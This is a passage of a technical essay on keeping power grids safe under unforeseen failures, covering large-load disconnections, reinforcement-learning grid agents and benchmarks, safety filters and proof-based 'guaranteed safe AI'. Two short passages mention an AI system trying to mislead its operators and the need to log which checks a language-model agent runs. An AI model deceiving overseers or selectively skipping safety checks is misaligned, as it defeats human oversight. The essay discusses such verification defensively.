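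NERC found from responses to its September 2025 alert that companies generally lacked adequate processes for dealing with computational loads, such as data centres and cryptocurrency mines. In April 2026, NERC (2026) wrote that current planning studies had not predicted the load losses. It issued a stronger alert in May, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), asking planners to obtain data on these sites' protection and to identify credible contingencies in which many of them disconnect together. Companies had to respond to the alert but don't have to carry out these actions.

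In July 2026, the US energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of the year, but PJM does not expect the requirement for large loads to stay connected through brief disturbances until 2027. PJM proposed its own requirements in September, according to *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026).

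### Demand as a fixed input

A simulator that reads demand from a forecast will get this kind of event wrong even if the forecast was perfect until the fault. Suppose 60 of the 100 megawatts in the two-line example go to a data centre, and the local generator is supplying 30. The agent simulates the loss of one line and predicts that the other will carry 70 megawatts. But when the line fails, the data centre switches to its backup supply, and the remaining line carries only 10. An agent that checks only for overloads would count the lower load as an improvement, but the actual danger is high voltage, which it isn't measuring.

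The agent's next decision could be worse. It now observes a total demand of 40 megawatts and simulates switching off the expensive local generator. In the simulation, the remaining line carries 40 megawatts, half its limit, so the agent switches the generator off. Two hours later, the data centre's staff reconnect it, demand returns to 100 megawatts and the line is 25% over its limit. The simulation was correct for the demand the agent observed, but the fault had temporarily lowered that demand.

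The simplest remedy is to attach the load loss to the fault on the contingency list, so that every simulation of losing that line also removes 60 megawatts of load. The agent should then simulate the same outage with the load back in service. A wider margin around the forecast would not fix the problem, because the drop in load is not a random error in the usual sense.

A more complete remedy is to move the data centre's behaviour from the disturbance into the model f, so that the simulator computes demand from the voltage. The state must then include the number of recent dips, because the third dip has a different effect from the first. The simulator must also represent events lasting a few hundredths of a second, which an ordinary power-flow calculation cannot do. It needs each site's protection settings too, which the owners know but the grid operator may not.

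Like the Iberian cascade, these load reductions are too fast for an agent that acts every five minutes. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that they happen within seconds and leave little or no room to respond in real time. The agent can therefore limit the damage only by preparing the grid in advance to absorb the loss.

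## How well do trained grid agents handle failures they could not foresee?

An agent can also prepare for failures by practising on thousands of them in a simulator before it goes into service. Much of the evidence on whether this works comes from RTE's Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, held from 2019 to 2023, and from later benchmarks that reuse the same grids.

### The competitions

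The first competition had no surprise failures. Agents ran a grid of 14 substations for a simulated month, using only switching. In spring 2020 the organisers enlarged the grid to 36 substations and added scheduled maintenance. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the second competition of 2020 had two tracks. The robustness track introduced an opponent that attacked lines, and the adaptability track used a grid of 118 substations with a larger share of renewable power.

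The 2021 competition kept the attacks and let agents call for human help by raising an alarm. An agent gained points for raising a timely alarm before a blackout, and more if it named the correct area out of three. It lost points if a blackout came without a timely alarm. A limited alarm budget stopped agents from raising alarms constantly.

Most successful entries combined a shortlist of actions with simulation. The team that won both 2020 tracks used a neural network to give every action a probability. Its agent then simulated the most probable actions and took the one with the lowest risk, judged by the loads on the lines. The robustness runner-up built its agent in four stages. A "teacher" program searched the whole action set by simulation and recorded the actions it used, which gave a shortlist of 208. A "tutor" used simulation to pick the best of these in each situation, and a "junior"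 network learned to copy the tutor. A "senior" network then started from that copy and improved through reinforcement learning.

Agents did not need learning to place highly. The runner-up in the 2020 adaptability track followed fixed rules and simulated about 200 switching actions. In 2022, the second- and third-placed teams did not use learned agents either. The second-placed team had tried reinforcement learning but could not beat its own search with it. The third-placed team picked 1,000 line-switching actions at random, combined them with redispatching, and at each step took the option that most reduced the highest line loading. The 2022 winner did use learning, in a tree search over 2,000 actions.

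The survey's overview table lists 26 agents, from inside and outside the competitions. Eighteen faced an opponent, and 16 of those used simulation at some stage. Of the eight that faced no opponent, only two used it. This shows what designers found useful, but not how much simulation contributed, because all the prize-winning entries in the table that faced an opponent used it, leaving no comparison group. The rankings are also dated, since the last of these competitions took place in 2023.

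### Ten lines, once a day

The opponent in the 2020 robustness track attacked one line each day from a list of ten and kept it out of service for four hours. It never attacked the other 49 of the grid's 59 lines.

The ten possible line failures are listed contingencies that the agent meets often in training. If it trains on 1,000 simulated months of 28 days each, and the opponent picks its lines evenly, it sees 28,000 attacks, or 2,800 on each line, which is ample practice with all ten failures. It could even check them directly, since simulating 208 actions with each of the ten lines out takes 2,080 runs, or about two seconds at one millisecond per run. The agent still can't know which failure will come next, when it will come, or what state the grid will be in.

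Agents get much less practice with combinations of outages. If maintenance takes one line out of service 1% of the time, an attack on a particular second line will begin during that maintenance about once in 1,000 days. The same agent would see this 28 times in all its training, and perhaps never on a winter evening with high demand. It would never see some other failures, such as the loss of a line outside the list, a generator that trips because its relay has the wrong setting, or a data centre that drops its load after the third voltage dip. A perfect score on this track would show that an agent can handle ten known failures at unknown times, but not that it can handle unforeseen failures.

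Many of these agents also cannot prepare for an attack because they do nothing until the highest loading ratio passes an activation threshold, which lies between 0.8 and 1 in most of the surveyed agents. On the earlier two-line grid with a load of 100 megawatts, doing nothing gave a loading ratio of 0.63. An agent with a threshold of 0.95 would stay idle there without evaluating whether to run the local generator. If one line then failed, the ratio on the other would jump to 1.25, and the agent would start searching for a remedy only at that point.

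The rule avoids needless switching and lets the agent concentrate its learning on the few moments that matter. But it also means that these agents use simulation mainly to recover after an attack, when the simulation already starts from a grid without the lost line. Most of the competition results are therefore evidence about recovery, and much weaker evidence about whether an agent can leave the grid in a state that will survive the next attack.

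### Training against the worst case

The formal version of training against an opponent is a minimax problem:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\mu \in M} \; J(\pi, \mu)$$

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is the opponent's policy, M is the set of attack policies the opponent may use, and J is the agent's expected total reward when the two play each other. The designer wants the policy with the highest J against its worst opponent in M. In practice, training alternates between the two. The agent is held fixed while the opponent learns which attacks lower the agent's reward most, then the opponent is held fixed while the agent learns to withstand those attacks, and the cycle repeats.

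The problem is easier if the opponent picks lines at random. μ is then fixed, so there is nothing left to minimise, and the agent learns to do well on average against one pattern of attacks. The two problems can differ a lot. Suppose a grid can survive every attack except the loss of one particular line during a certain hour of the evening. If the opponent attacks once a day, choosing one of ten lines and one of 24 hours at random, it will find this weakness about once in 240 days. But an opponent that has learned where the weakness is will attack it every day, and the agent will have to deal with it or lose every time.

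The answer also depends on M. In the earlier example with costs, action B cost 3 and survived the loss of one line, while action C cost 10 and survived the loss of both. The minimax choice is B if the opponent may remove one line and C if it may remove two, however rarely both lines fail together. If the designer leaves the double failure out of M, training will produce B, and the results will show only that it withstands the worst case in M.

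A very large M causes a different problem. Some lines are bridges, whose loss cuts part of the grid off from the rest. Van der Sar and colleagues count one bridge among the 59 lines of the 36-substation grid and eight among the 186 lines of the 118-substation grid. Since an episode ends when a load or generator is cut off, an attack on a bridge ends it whatever the agent does. A worst-case opponent would learn to attack a bridge every time, so every policy would score equally badly and the agent would learn nothing. Designers therefore have good reason to leave bridges out, but the resulting score covers only failures for which a remedy exists.

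Even with a sensible M, the minimax guarantee holds only if the program has found the worst attack. A learning opponent may miss that attack for the same reasons that a learning agent may miss the best action. An agent that beats a weak opponent in training may therefore still fail against a stronger one.

### What training against attacks has achieved

The most informative comparison is in the 2025 survey. On the 14-substation grid, van der Sar and colleagues trained one group of agents without an opponent and another with one, then tested both groups with and without an opponent. All the agents used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The table gives the average share of a month-long episode that the baseline agents survived.

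| | Tested without attacks | Tested with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without attacks | 87.3% | 4.7% |
| Trained with attacks | 57.9% | 5.7% |

Agents trained with attacks survived roughly 39 hours on the attacked grid, compared with 32 for agents trained without them. On the grid without attacks, they survived about eight fewer days than the other group. No agent in either group completed an episode with attacks.

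Lack of practice may be one reason for the loss. If training episodes end on the second day, an agent spends most of its time in emergencies and sees little of ordinary operation. The opponent in these tests was also very hard to beat, and agents might have learned more from training against a milder one.

A simple rule for reconnecting lines improved survival more than training against an opponent did. An agent trained without attacks, and without any fixed rule for lines, survived 2.4% of an attacked episode. Adding a rule that reconnects lines whenever possible raised this to 4.8%. For an agent trained with attacks, the rule raised survival from 3.8% to 5.5%. Writing the rule requires no machine learning, and it works for any line, including those that no opponent has attacked.

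Restricting the agent's choices also helped. One action set in the survey contains only nine ways of splitting substations, drawn from configurations in which every busbar in use has at least two lines connected to it, so losing one line can't disconnect the busbar. This builds some protection against line failures into the actions, so the agent doesn't have to learn it. With this set, survival under attack rose from 5.7% to 6.9%.

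The survey then combined the best settings into one agent for each condition. The agent trained without attacks survived 96.9% of the episode, while the one that faced attacks survived 8.6%, or about two and a half days. Both fell short of the survey's greedy baseline, which does no learning. It simulates the available actions and takes the one that most reduces the highest line loading. On this small grid, searching after each failure worked better than anything the agents had learned in advance.

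The table only partly shows whether such gains carry over to new attacks. The agents in the first row had never met any kind of attack in training, yet they did almost as well as the agents that had. The second group presumably trained and tested against the same opponent, so its extra percentage point is a gain on familiar attacks. Testing whether that gain generalises would require training agents with one set of lines under attack and testing them with another set under attack.

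Other researchers have trained agents on examples of how to prepare for failures. An agent from 2023 extended the four-stage method with a second teacher, which simulated each switching action together with the loss of each line from a chosen subset and kept the actions that left the grid safest. This enlarged the shortlist from 208 actions to 508. The competition score rose from 46.89 to 49.12, but the second teacher may account for only part of the gain, because the same update also improved the code and made the agent return the grid to its original layout when doing so was safe. The winners of the 2023 competition used a similar scheme with three teachers, one for ordinary overloads, one for the moments after an attack, and one for limiting the damage from a possible future attack.

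A follow-up to the 2023 agent looked for whole grid layouts that had proved safe after a failure. It started steering the grid towards one of them at a somewhat lower loading than usual, because getting there often takes several switching actions. On the 118-substation grid from the 2022 competition, average survival rose from 1,160 steps to 1,436, or from about four days to five. This gain was larger than the one from the second teacher, and it came from acting earlier and aiming for a more robust layout. However, the layouts came from failures seen in simulation, so they may still be weak against others.

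### Why the RL2Grid figures are hard to read

Competition entries are difficult to compare because each team chose its own inputs and action list. To fix this, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) designed a standard benchmark, *RL2Grid*, with grid operators in France, Britain and Germany. It uses the competition grids, but every episode lasts a month. The score is the survival rate, so an agent that always keeps the grid running for the full month gets 1.

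The table shows the best PPO results in the benchmark's first version, from March 2025. The second-to-last column gives the number of switching actions the agent could use, out of the total available on that grid.

| Grid | Opponent | Lines | Actions allowed | Best PPO survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | No | 20 | 50 of 209 | 0.99 |
| 36 substations | Yes | 59 | 50 of 66,978 | 0.29 |
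| 118 substations | No | 186 | 50 of 72,461 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations | Yes | 186 | 50 of 73,328 | 0.28 |

The drop from 0.99 to 0.29 does not measure the effect of surprise failures. In the last two rows, the agents did better on the large grid with attacks than on the one without, and attacks are very unlikely to have made the task easier. The two versions differ in other ways, including the number of loads (91 with attacks, 99 without) and the presence of batteries, and these differences evidently affected the scores more than the attacks did.

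The first two rows differ even more. The second grid has three times as many lines. Fifty actions are about a quarter of those possible on the small grid and less than a tenth of a percent of those possible on the larger one, although the designers chose them by ranking a sample of actions in simulation. The larger grid's agents may also have had less practice, because the researchers limited each training run to 48 hours and a larger grid presumably takes longer to simulate.

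The benchmark includes a 36-substation grid with maintenance and no opponent. It would have been the natural comparison for the second row, but the published tests did not include it.

Fixed rules also account for much of the score. Plain PPO reached 0.74 on the small grid and between 0.04 and 0.07 on the other three. With a rule that leaves the grid alone while every loading ratio is below 0.95, it reached 0.99 on the small grid and 0.17 on the 36-substation grid. Adding a second rule, which restores the original layout one substation at a time once the danger has passed, raised the score on the 36-substation grid to 0.29. The second rule may help against attacks, since a grid still in the layout from its last emergency may be badly placed for the next one. But it also raised PPO's score from 0.13 to 0.18 on the large grid without an opponent, so attacks can't be the whole explanation.

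These agents used model-free algorithms, which learn from experience and then respond directly to what they observe. The benchmark's code allows an agent to simulate actions, but none of these agents planned ahead with a model of the grid. Their low scores on the larger grids and high score on the small one are therefore not evidence for or against forward simulation.

Marchesini and colleagues don't think random attacks test security well enough either. They recommend that future environments test the loss of every component, one at a time, or use an adversary built for the particular method under test. Testing each loss would measure how much of a list the agent can handle, as in the N-1 checks described earlier, while using an adversary would come closer to the minimax problem. Neither test would cover a failure that the simulator can't represent.

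### Several agents on one grid

Real grids have several operators, each responsible for an area, so *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) divides the grid among several agents. Depending on the setting, agents can see the whole grid or only their own part. The 14-substation grid again has no opponent, while the 36- and 118-substation grids have maintenance and attacks.

On the small grid, a multi-agent version of PPO that controlled only the switching survived 79% of the time over two years of test data. An agent that did nothing survived 18%, and a single PPO agent that saw the entire grid survived 38%. Under RL2Grid's settings, PPO had scored 74% on a grid of this size without extra rules and 99% with the idle rule. PPO's scores on 14 substations without attacks therefore ranged from 38% to 99%, depending on its available actions and added rules.

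On the 118-substation grid, agents that controlled switching survived almost none of the episode. Agents that adjusted generators, curtailed wind and solar power and used batteries did much better:

| Agent on the 118-substation grid | Survival rate |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.29 |
| Only reconnects lines | 0.34 |
| Several agents, multi-agent PPO | 0.58 |
| One PPO agent that sees the whole grid | 0.67 |

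Both groups worked on the same attacked grid, so the attacks alone can't explain why one group failed and the other survived for more than half the week. The switching agents apparently did worse than having no agent.

Marchesini and colleagues give four reasons why the switching agents failed on larger grids. Useful sequences of switches are very rare among tens of thousands of options. Relieving a line in one area can overload another far away. An agent that observes only its own area can't easily tell which of its actions caused a problem that appears later or elsewhere. Because a switch can't be reversed immediately, an early mistake may be impossible to repair. All four would make the task hard even if no line failed unexpectedly.

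The generator results are the better evidence on attacks. Reconnecting lines raised survival by only five points over doing nothing, and the best learned agent added another 33. Learning clearly helped to keep an attacked grid running, but the survival rate doesn't show how much of that gain came from handling the attacks and how much from handling ordinary changes in demand and wind.

It can't easily be compared across benchmarks either, because it depends on the length of the episode. Suppose one attack comes at the start of each day, the agent handles each with probability p, and nothing else ever goes wrong. The expected survival rate over T days is then

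$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} p^k$$

| Share of attacks handled | Survival rate over 7 days | Survival rate over 28 days | Chance of completing 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.30 | 5% |
| 95% | 0.82 | 0.52 | 24% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.87 | 75% |

The same agent scores 0.67 over a week and 0.30 over a month. The 118-substation episodes in MARL2GRID-TR last a week and those in RL2Grid last a month, so a score of 0.67 in the first could reflect no more skill than 0.30 in the second. Real agents also fail for reasons other than attacks, so this table is not a reliable way to infer an agent's success rate per attack from a published score. It does show that an agent can have a low survival rate despite a fairly high success rate per attack. For example, an agent that handled nine attacks out of ten would still black out the grid about every ten days.

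### An experiment that would isolate the value of simulation

The results so far come from agents that differ in their use of simulation and in at least five other ways: grid size, action list, fixed rules, training budget and the attacks they faced. Comparing these agents therefore can't show how much simulation itself helps.

A cleaner experiment would train one network on one grid, with attacks on a fixed list of lines, and then test it in several versions that differ only in what happens between the network's ranking and the final action:

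1. The agent takes the network's top-ranked action without simulating it.
2. It simulates the 20 top-ranked actions with the forecast and takes the best.
3. It simulates the same 20 actions with the forecast, and also with each line on the training list out of service.
4. It works like the third version, but the program tells it which line will fail next and when, and it simulates that failure instead of the list.

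Comparing the second version with the first would measure the benefit of looking ahead, and comparing the third with the second would measure the added benefit of preparing for listed failures. The fourth can't exist in practice, but the amount by which it outperformed the third would show how much is lost because nobody knows which failure will come.

Every version would start from the same saved grid states and face the same demand and attacks. Researchers would record the survival rate and the share of attacks each version survives. They would also have to drop the activation threshold or apply it to the loadings predicted after a failure. Otherwise, the third version would stay inactive while current loadings were below the threshold and would not use the extra simulations.

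The test should cover four conditions: no attack, attacks on lines in the training list, attacks on lines never attacked in training, and attacks on pairs of lines. The 36-substation grid has enough lines for this. If the training list has ten lines and the test leaves out the grid's single bridge, 48 lines remain that were never attacked in training. Starting each of those failures from ten different grid states gives 480 attacks, roughly enough to distinguish a version that survives 90% of attacks from one that survives 95%. Using the same attacks on every version should make the comparison more precise. Repeating the training several times would show whether the result depends on a single unusually good training run.

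My guess is that simulation will carry over to new lines better than the network does, because the solver computes the flows after a line fails just as accurately whether or not the agent has practised that failure. The network's ranking is the weak point because it was learned from ten failures. For an eleventh, the right remedy may be ranked 500th, where the agent will never simulate it. A fifth version could test this by searching all 66,978 actions whenever none of the top 20 removes the overload. At one millisecond per run, this takes 67 seconds, which fits between two decisions on this grid.

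The third version's advantage should be smaller before an attack, because it prepares only for the ten lines on its list. It would be ready for the loss of an unlisted line only where the same precaution happened to help. If it did no better than the second version on the 48 unlisted lines, that would be direct evidence that simulating the loss of listed lines does little to protect against the loss of others.

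The same design would suit an agent built on a language model that runs a power-flow program before it acts. If the program calculates only the effect of the proposed switch on the present grid, the check covers no future failure, however well the model explains its choice. The check covers the loss of each listed line only if the program also removes those lines one at a time. A language model may choose which cases to run, and may choose different ones on different evenings, so researchers would need either a log of every case behind each decision or software that runs the whole list regardless of what the model requests.

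## What can safety filters and fallback controllers guarantee?

A learned controller that survives 95% of simulated attacks may still cause a blackout on the real grid. A safety filter checks each action the controller proposes and replaces any it can't show to be safe. The safety guarantee comes from the filter, so it holds even if the controller is badly trained, provided the filter's model and its assumptions about disturbances are right.

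### States the controller can always stay within

Suppose the water level in a tank must stay within 10 centimetres of a target. In each step, a pump can raise or lower the level by up to 2 centimetres, and rain, leaks and changing use can move it by up to 1 centimetre either way. If x is the distance from the target, u the pump's effect and w the disturbance, the next level x′ is

$$x' = x + u + w, \qquad |x| \le 10, \quad |u| \le 2, \quad |w| \le 1$$

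A robust control invariant set is a set of states the controller never has to leave. From every state in it, at least one allowed action keeps the next state in the set for every disturbance in the disturbance set. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives the condition for linear systems:

$$\text{for all } x \in \Omega \text{ there exists } u \in \mathcal{U} \text{ such that } Ax + Bu + w \in \Omega \text{ for all } w \in \mathcal{W}$$

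Here Ω is the invariant set, 𝒰 is the set of allowed actions and 𝒲 is the disturbance set. The matrices A and B describe how the state and the action affect the next state, and both equal 1 for the tank.

The tank's whole range from −10 to 10 is such a set. At a level of 10, the pump can lower the water by at least 1 centimetre, and the worst disturbance then raises it back to 10 at most. The next level is therefore still in the range, and the same argument applies to every later step.

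In many systems, some states are within the limits, but no action can keep the system there. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from a wall, it hasn't crashed yet, but it can't avoid crashing. The invariant set therefore contains only states in which the car is at least its stopping distance from the wall. If a wet road could reduce the braking to 5 metres per second squared, the required distance at this speed grows to 40 metres.

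### How a filter checks an action

The tank's filter accepts an action when |x + u| ≤ 9, which leaves 1 centimetre for the disturbance. If the level is 8.5 and the learned controller proposes raising it by 1, the filter substitutes the nearest acceptable action, a rise of 0.5.

This test is short because the invariant set is known, but finding the set is hard for larger systems. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares the main approaches. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from the forbidden states to find the largest safe set, usually on a grid of sample points. At 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion, so the method is impractical for a whole power network. A control barrier function is a formula that is positive inside a safe set, combined with a rule that limits how fast its value may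 fall. This approach takes less computation, but it generally covers only part of the largest safe set, and a suitable formula is hard to find for nonlinear systems.

A predictive safety filter needs only a small safe set, often close to normal operation, and a way of getting back to it:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The filter simulates the action under every disturbance in the disturbance set, which gives a range of possible next states.
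3. From that range, it simulates a fallback plan, again under every allowed disturbance. It checks that the system stays within its limits throughout and ends in the small safe set, where a simple controller can hold it.
4. If the plan passes, the filter accepts the proposed action. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest action that passes, or the fallback controller takes over.
5. The filter repeats the check at the next step with new measurements.

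For the tank, let the small safe set be all levels within 3 centimetres of the target, and let the fallback pump towards the target by up to 2 centimetres per step. The level is 8, and the learned controller proposes raising it by 1. The next level could then be anywhere from 8 to 10. Even under the worst disturbances, the fallback lowers the top of this range by 1 centimetre per step, so after seven steps the level is at most 3. The bottom of the range never falls below −1. The filter therefore accepts the action. It would reject a rise of 2, because the level could then reach 11.

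The filter always has a fallback plan because its previous check showed that the plan would work from any state the system could now be in. If every new proposal fails the check, the controller can continue with that plan. Control engineers call this recursive feasibility. It requires a valid plan at the start and a small, invariant safe set.

Simulating a thousand random disturbances would not be enough for step 3, because the worst one might not be among them. For the tank, the filter only has to track the highest and lowest possible levels. In more complicated systems, it can shrink the limits used in the simulation to leave room for the disturbances. Schoellig and colleagues also describe a variant called model predictive shielding, which simulates one fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan.

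On the two-line grid, a filter of this kind could let the agent switch off the local generator, with a restart as the fallback. The filter would allow this only if, after one line failed, the other could withstand the overload for the ten minutes the generator needs to restart.

### Why the filter needs no forecast of the next disturbance

The definition of the invariant set requires one action that works for every disturbance in the disturbance set, chosen before the disturbance occurs. The filter therefore satisfies the rule that a decision can't depend on information that has not arrived. It requires no forecast of whether rain or a leak will come next, or of how likely either is. N-1 security works the same way, with the contingency list as the disturbance set.

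A controller that could predict each disturbance could cancel it and hold the tank at exactly 10 centimetres, but without those predictions it can't aim higher than 9.

But the guarantee fails if a disturbance is outside the set. Suppose the filter has accepted an action that gives x + u = 9, and the disturbance is 3. The level rises to 12 and breaks the limit, although the filter applied its rule correctly. If the disturbance then returns to its normal range, the pump can bring the level back within two steps even in the worst case. If it stays at 3, the pump removes 2 centimetres per step while the disturbance adds 3, so the level keeps rising by 1 centimetre per step and no controller can bring it back with that pump.

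Starting from the target level would have delayed the breach. With x + u = 0, the same disturbance raises the level to 3 and then by 1 centimetre per step, so the level doesn't break the limit until the ninth step. The guarantee is the same for both starting points, because both are safe against every disturbance of up to 1.

### The cost of a wider disturbance set

The obvious response is to allow for larger disturbances from the beginning. The table shows what this does to the tank's filter.

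| Largest disturbance allowed | The filter accepts | Actions left at a level of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | \|x + u\| ≤ 10 | Anything from −2 to 0 |
| 1 | \|x + u\| ≤ 9 | Anything from −2 to −1 |
| 2 | \|x + u\| ≤ 8 | Only −2 |
| 3 | No guarantee is possible | None |

Raising the disturbance bound from 1 to 2 removes another centimetre of usable range and leaves the learned controller no choice of action at the edge. Above 2, no invariant set exists within any fixed limits, because a persistent disturbance exceeds the pump's capacity. Only a bigger pump can fix this, just as some grids can withstand the loss of two lines at once only if new lines are built.

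More realistic methods face the same trade-off. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters*, making the filter more robust shrinks the certified safe set and makes the filter more restrictive in ordinary operation. Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025) argue in *L1-DRAC* that worst-case analysis of bounded disturbances is overly conservative because it uses only the range of the disturbances and ignores how often each occurs. Their method instead guarantees that the actual distribution of states stays within a stated distance of the one the model predicts. This is less conservative, but some individual runs can still go badly because the guarantee applies to the distribution as a whole.

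### Adapting the margin during operation

Several recent methods start with a cautious filter and relax or tighten it as data arrive. In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) begin with a safety margin that they assume is large enough. In the tank example, this would be the 1 centimetre that lowers the limit from 10 to 9. After each step, the program compares the result with the model's prediction and records whether the error exceeded a smaller candidate margin, such as 0.5 centimetres.

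Each candidate has a running score that starts at 1. In one of the paper's examples, each step within the candidate margin multiplies the score by 1.05, and each step beyond it by 0.55. The program certifies the candidate when the score reaches 20, which takes at least 62 steps. If the risk of exceeding the candidate margin were always 10% or more, the score would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. That bound holds even if the program checks the score after every step, whereas repeated checking makes a false result more likely with many ordinary statistical tests.

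A certificate shows only that the risk was low at an earlier time. To use it now, the method needs a known limit on how much the risk could have risen since then. If the possible rise is too large, the controller returns to the full margin.

Trakas and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot in a maze. They limited the chance of breaking the barrier condition to 30% per step. Breaking the condition doesn't necessarily mean a collision, because it also limits how fast the robot may approach the edge of the safe set. The table gives results for one of their five settings.

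| Filter | Average margin, as a share of the full one | Time to finish | Violations of the barrier condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full margin | 100% | 54.4 s | 0% |
| Adaptive, with a uniform limit on rising risk | 97% | 54.4 s | 0.1% |
| Adaptive, with limits based on nearby obstacles | 52% | 51.3 s | 7.4% |
| No margin | 0% | 48.7 s | 24.9% |

The best adaptive version recovered about half the time lost to the full margin and stayed well below the 30% limit. The version with the cruder limit on rising risk saved no time. The benefit therefore depended on detailed knowledge of how the risk could change, including a bound on how quickly the disturbances could change. A sudden change of the kind that worries grid operators would exceed that bound.

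A limit of 30% per step also gives little assurance over a whole journey. The paper's bound on the chance of leaving the safe set passes 97% within ten steps of the earliest possible certification. To keep the risk near 1% over 1,000 steps, the limit per step would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Even with no exceedances, the program would take roughly 300,000 steps, or almost three years at five minutes per step, to certify a smaller margin at that level.

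*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter that adjusts when it hands over to a fallback. The filter uses a neural network to estimate how safe an action is, then compares that estimate with a new one made after the action. It also keeps a working error rate and hands over sooner when that rate is low. With a target of 20%, each estimate that proves too optimistic lowers the rate by 0.04 and each sound one raises it by 0.01, so four sound estimates offset one bad one.

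In the long run, this keeps bad estimates to about 20% or less, but they can still cluster. After a long stretch of good estimates, about 25 bad ones could occur in a row before the filter had to switch, and a single one may be enough to cause a crash. Huriot and colleagues therefore call the guarantee soft, and they don't claim that the learned fallback is safe.

In a simulated driving task of 1,000 steps, the car spent 287 steps in states rated unsafe without a filter, 140 with a fixed-threshold filter and 20 with the strictest adaptive filter. It reached 5.9 goals without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive one, so both filters cut the number of goals reached by about 80% or more. The safety ratings came from the same learned estimate that the filters used, so an error in that estimate could cause both the filter and the test to miss real danger.

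The safety filter in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) divides the unused part of a total risk budget among the remaining steps. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, it initially allows 0.1 per step. If the controller has used 8 by the halfway point, the allowance falls to 0.04, and dense or changing traffic reduces it further. In four simulated driving environments, the average collision rate was 8.2% with no filter and 0.7% with this one. This comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from adapting the allowance, rather than from having a filter at all.

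The budget rule also has a weakness, because unused budget accumulates. If the controller uses none of its budget for 99 steps, the basic formula allows a cost of 10 on the 100th, a hundred times the original allowance. The method's guarantee also assumes that an acceptable fallback action exists in every state the controller reaches, which is not true in the tank with a disturbance of 3.

Adjusting the disturbance set itself can run into the same problem. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) continually updates a bound on the disturbance and feeds it to a robust controller, which must be able to find a safe action under each new bound. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) points out that adaptive controllers may also break their limits while they are still learning,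 and proposes a filter that accounts for the tracking error during this period.

All these methods learn from past errors, which can be dangerous when large disturbances are rare. Suppose the tank's disturbances stay below 0.5 for months, and an adaptive filter reduces its margin from 1 to 0.5, so the learned controller aims for 9.5. When a disturbance of 1 arrives, the level reaches 10.5, although the original filter would have kept it at 10. On a grid, adaptation suits the margin for everyday forecast errors much better than the reserve for losing a line, which is still needed after a year without a failure on that line.

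### Proof relative to a world model

Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" extend this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general. Researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell set out the idea in 2024. It has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

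The strongest argument for it is that a proof covers cases nobody has tried. Tests of the tank's controller might cover a million sequences of disturbances, but the proof covers every sequence the model allows. Engineers also don't have to understand the learned controller. A large and opaque AI system could propose both the action and the proof, and a much smaller program could check the proof. This would work even if the AI system were trying to mislead its operators, because a false proof would fail the check. Engineers could then concentrate on the model and the specification, which they can read and criticise. For the tank, they would need to decide whether the assumption |w| ≤ 1 is true.

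*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a proof can work for a small learned controller. The program starts with boxes that contain all the permitted starting states. It then computes boxes that contain every state the system could reach in the next step, and repeats this. If the boxes never overlap the unsafe region, the controller is safe for the period covered. If the next set of boxes also fits inside the present one, the program has found an invariant set, and the controller is safe indefinitely.

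When the boxes overlap the unsafe region, the program looks for a different action that avoids it. If no action at that step would work, the program goes back one step and tries again. It then changes the controller's action only in the affected regions, so that it doesn't introduce new faults elsewhere, and repeats the proof. The method repaired unsafe controllers in three simulated tasks, including adaptive cruise control and docking. A successful proof means that the controller is safe, as long as the boxes include everything the real system can do. Because the boxes are larger than necessary, the proof can also fail for a safe controller.

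The main objection is to that last condition. The proof can't establish it, because it is a claim about the world and not about the model. If the proof is correct, then over any period

$$P(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{something happens that the model excludes})$$

The proof doesn't give a value for the right-hand side. Before the Iberian blackout, the Spanish operator's studies assumed that generators would absorb as much reactive power as they were required to, but many didn't. A formal proof based on the same assumption would have been valid but would not have prevented the blackout. It might have made matters worse if operators had kept less in reserve because of it. The more open the system's surroundings, the more likely the proof's assumptions are to leave out the decisive event.

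Supporters have three good replies. First, testing in a simulator also depends on a model and covers only part of what that model allows, so leaving out an event weakens tests at least as much as proofs. Second, the tank's proof covers every cause that has the same effect, as a simulated line loss does. Third, the controller can monitor the assumption by calculating the disturbance after each step as x′ − x − u. A value above 1 shows that the proof no longer applies.

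The replies justify using proofs, but they don't remove the objection. A model broad enough to include every serious event may leave no action that the verifier can approve, as with the tank when the disturbance was 3. Monitoring can also come too late. It would give operators eight steps if the tank started at its target, but none if it started from x + u = 9. The Iberian cascade took 27 seconds. "Guaranteed" is therefore a fair description of the model, but whether it is fair for the real system depends on evidence that the proof doesn't provide. That evidence is easier to gather for a docking spacecraft than for a car in city traffic.

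### When the fallback is overloaded

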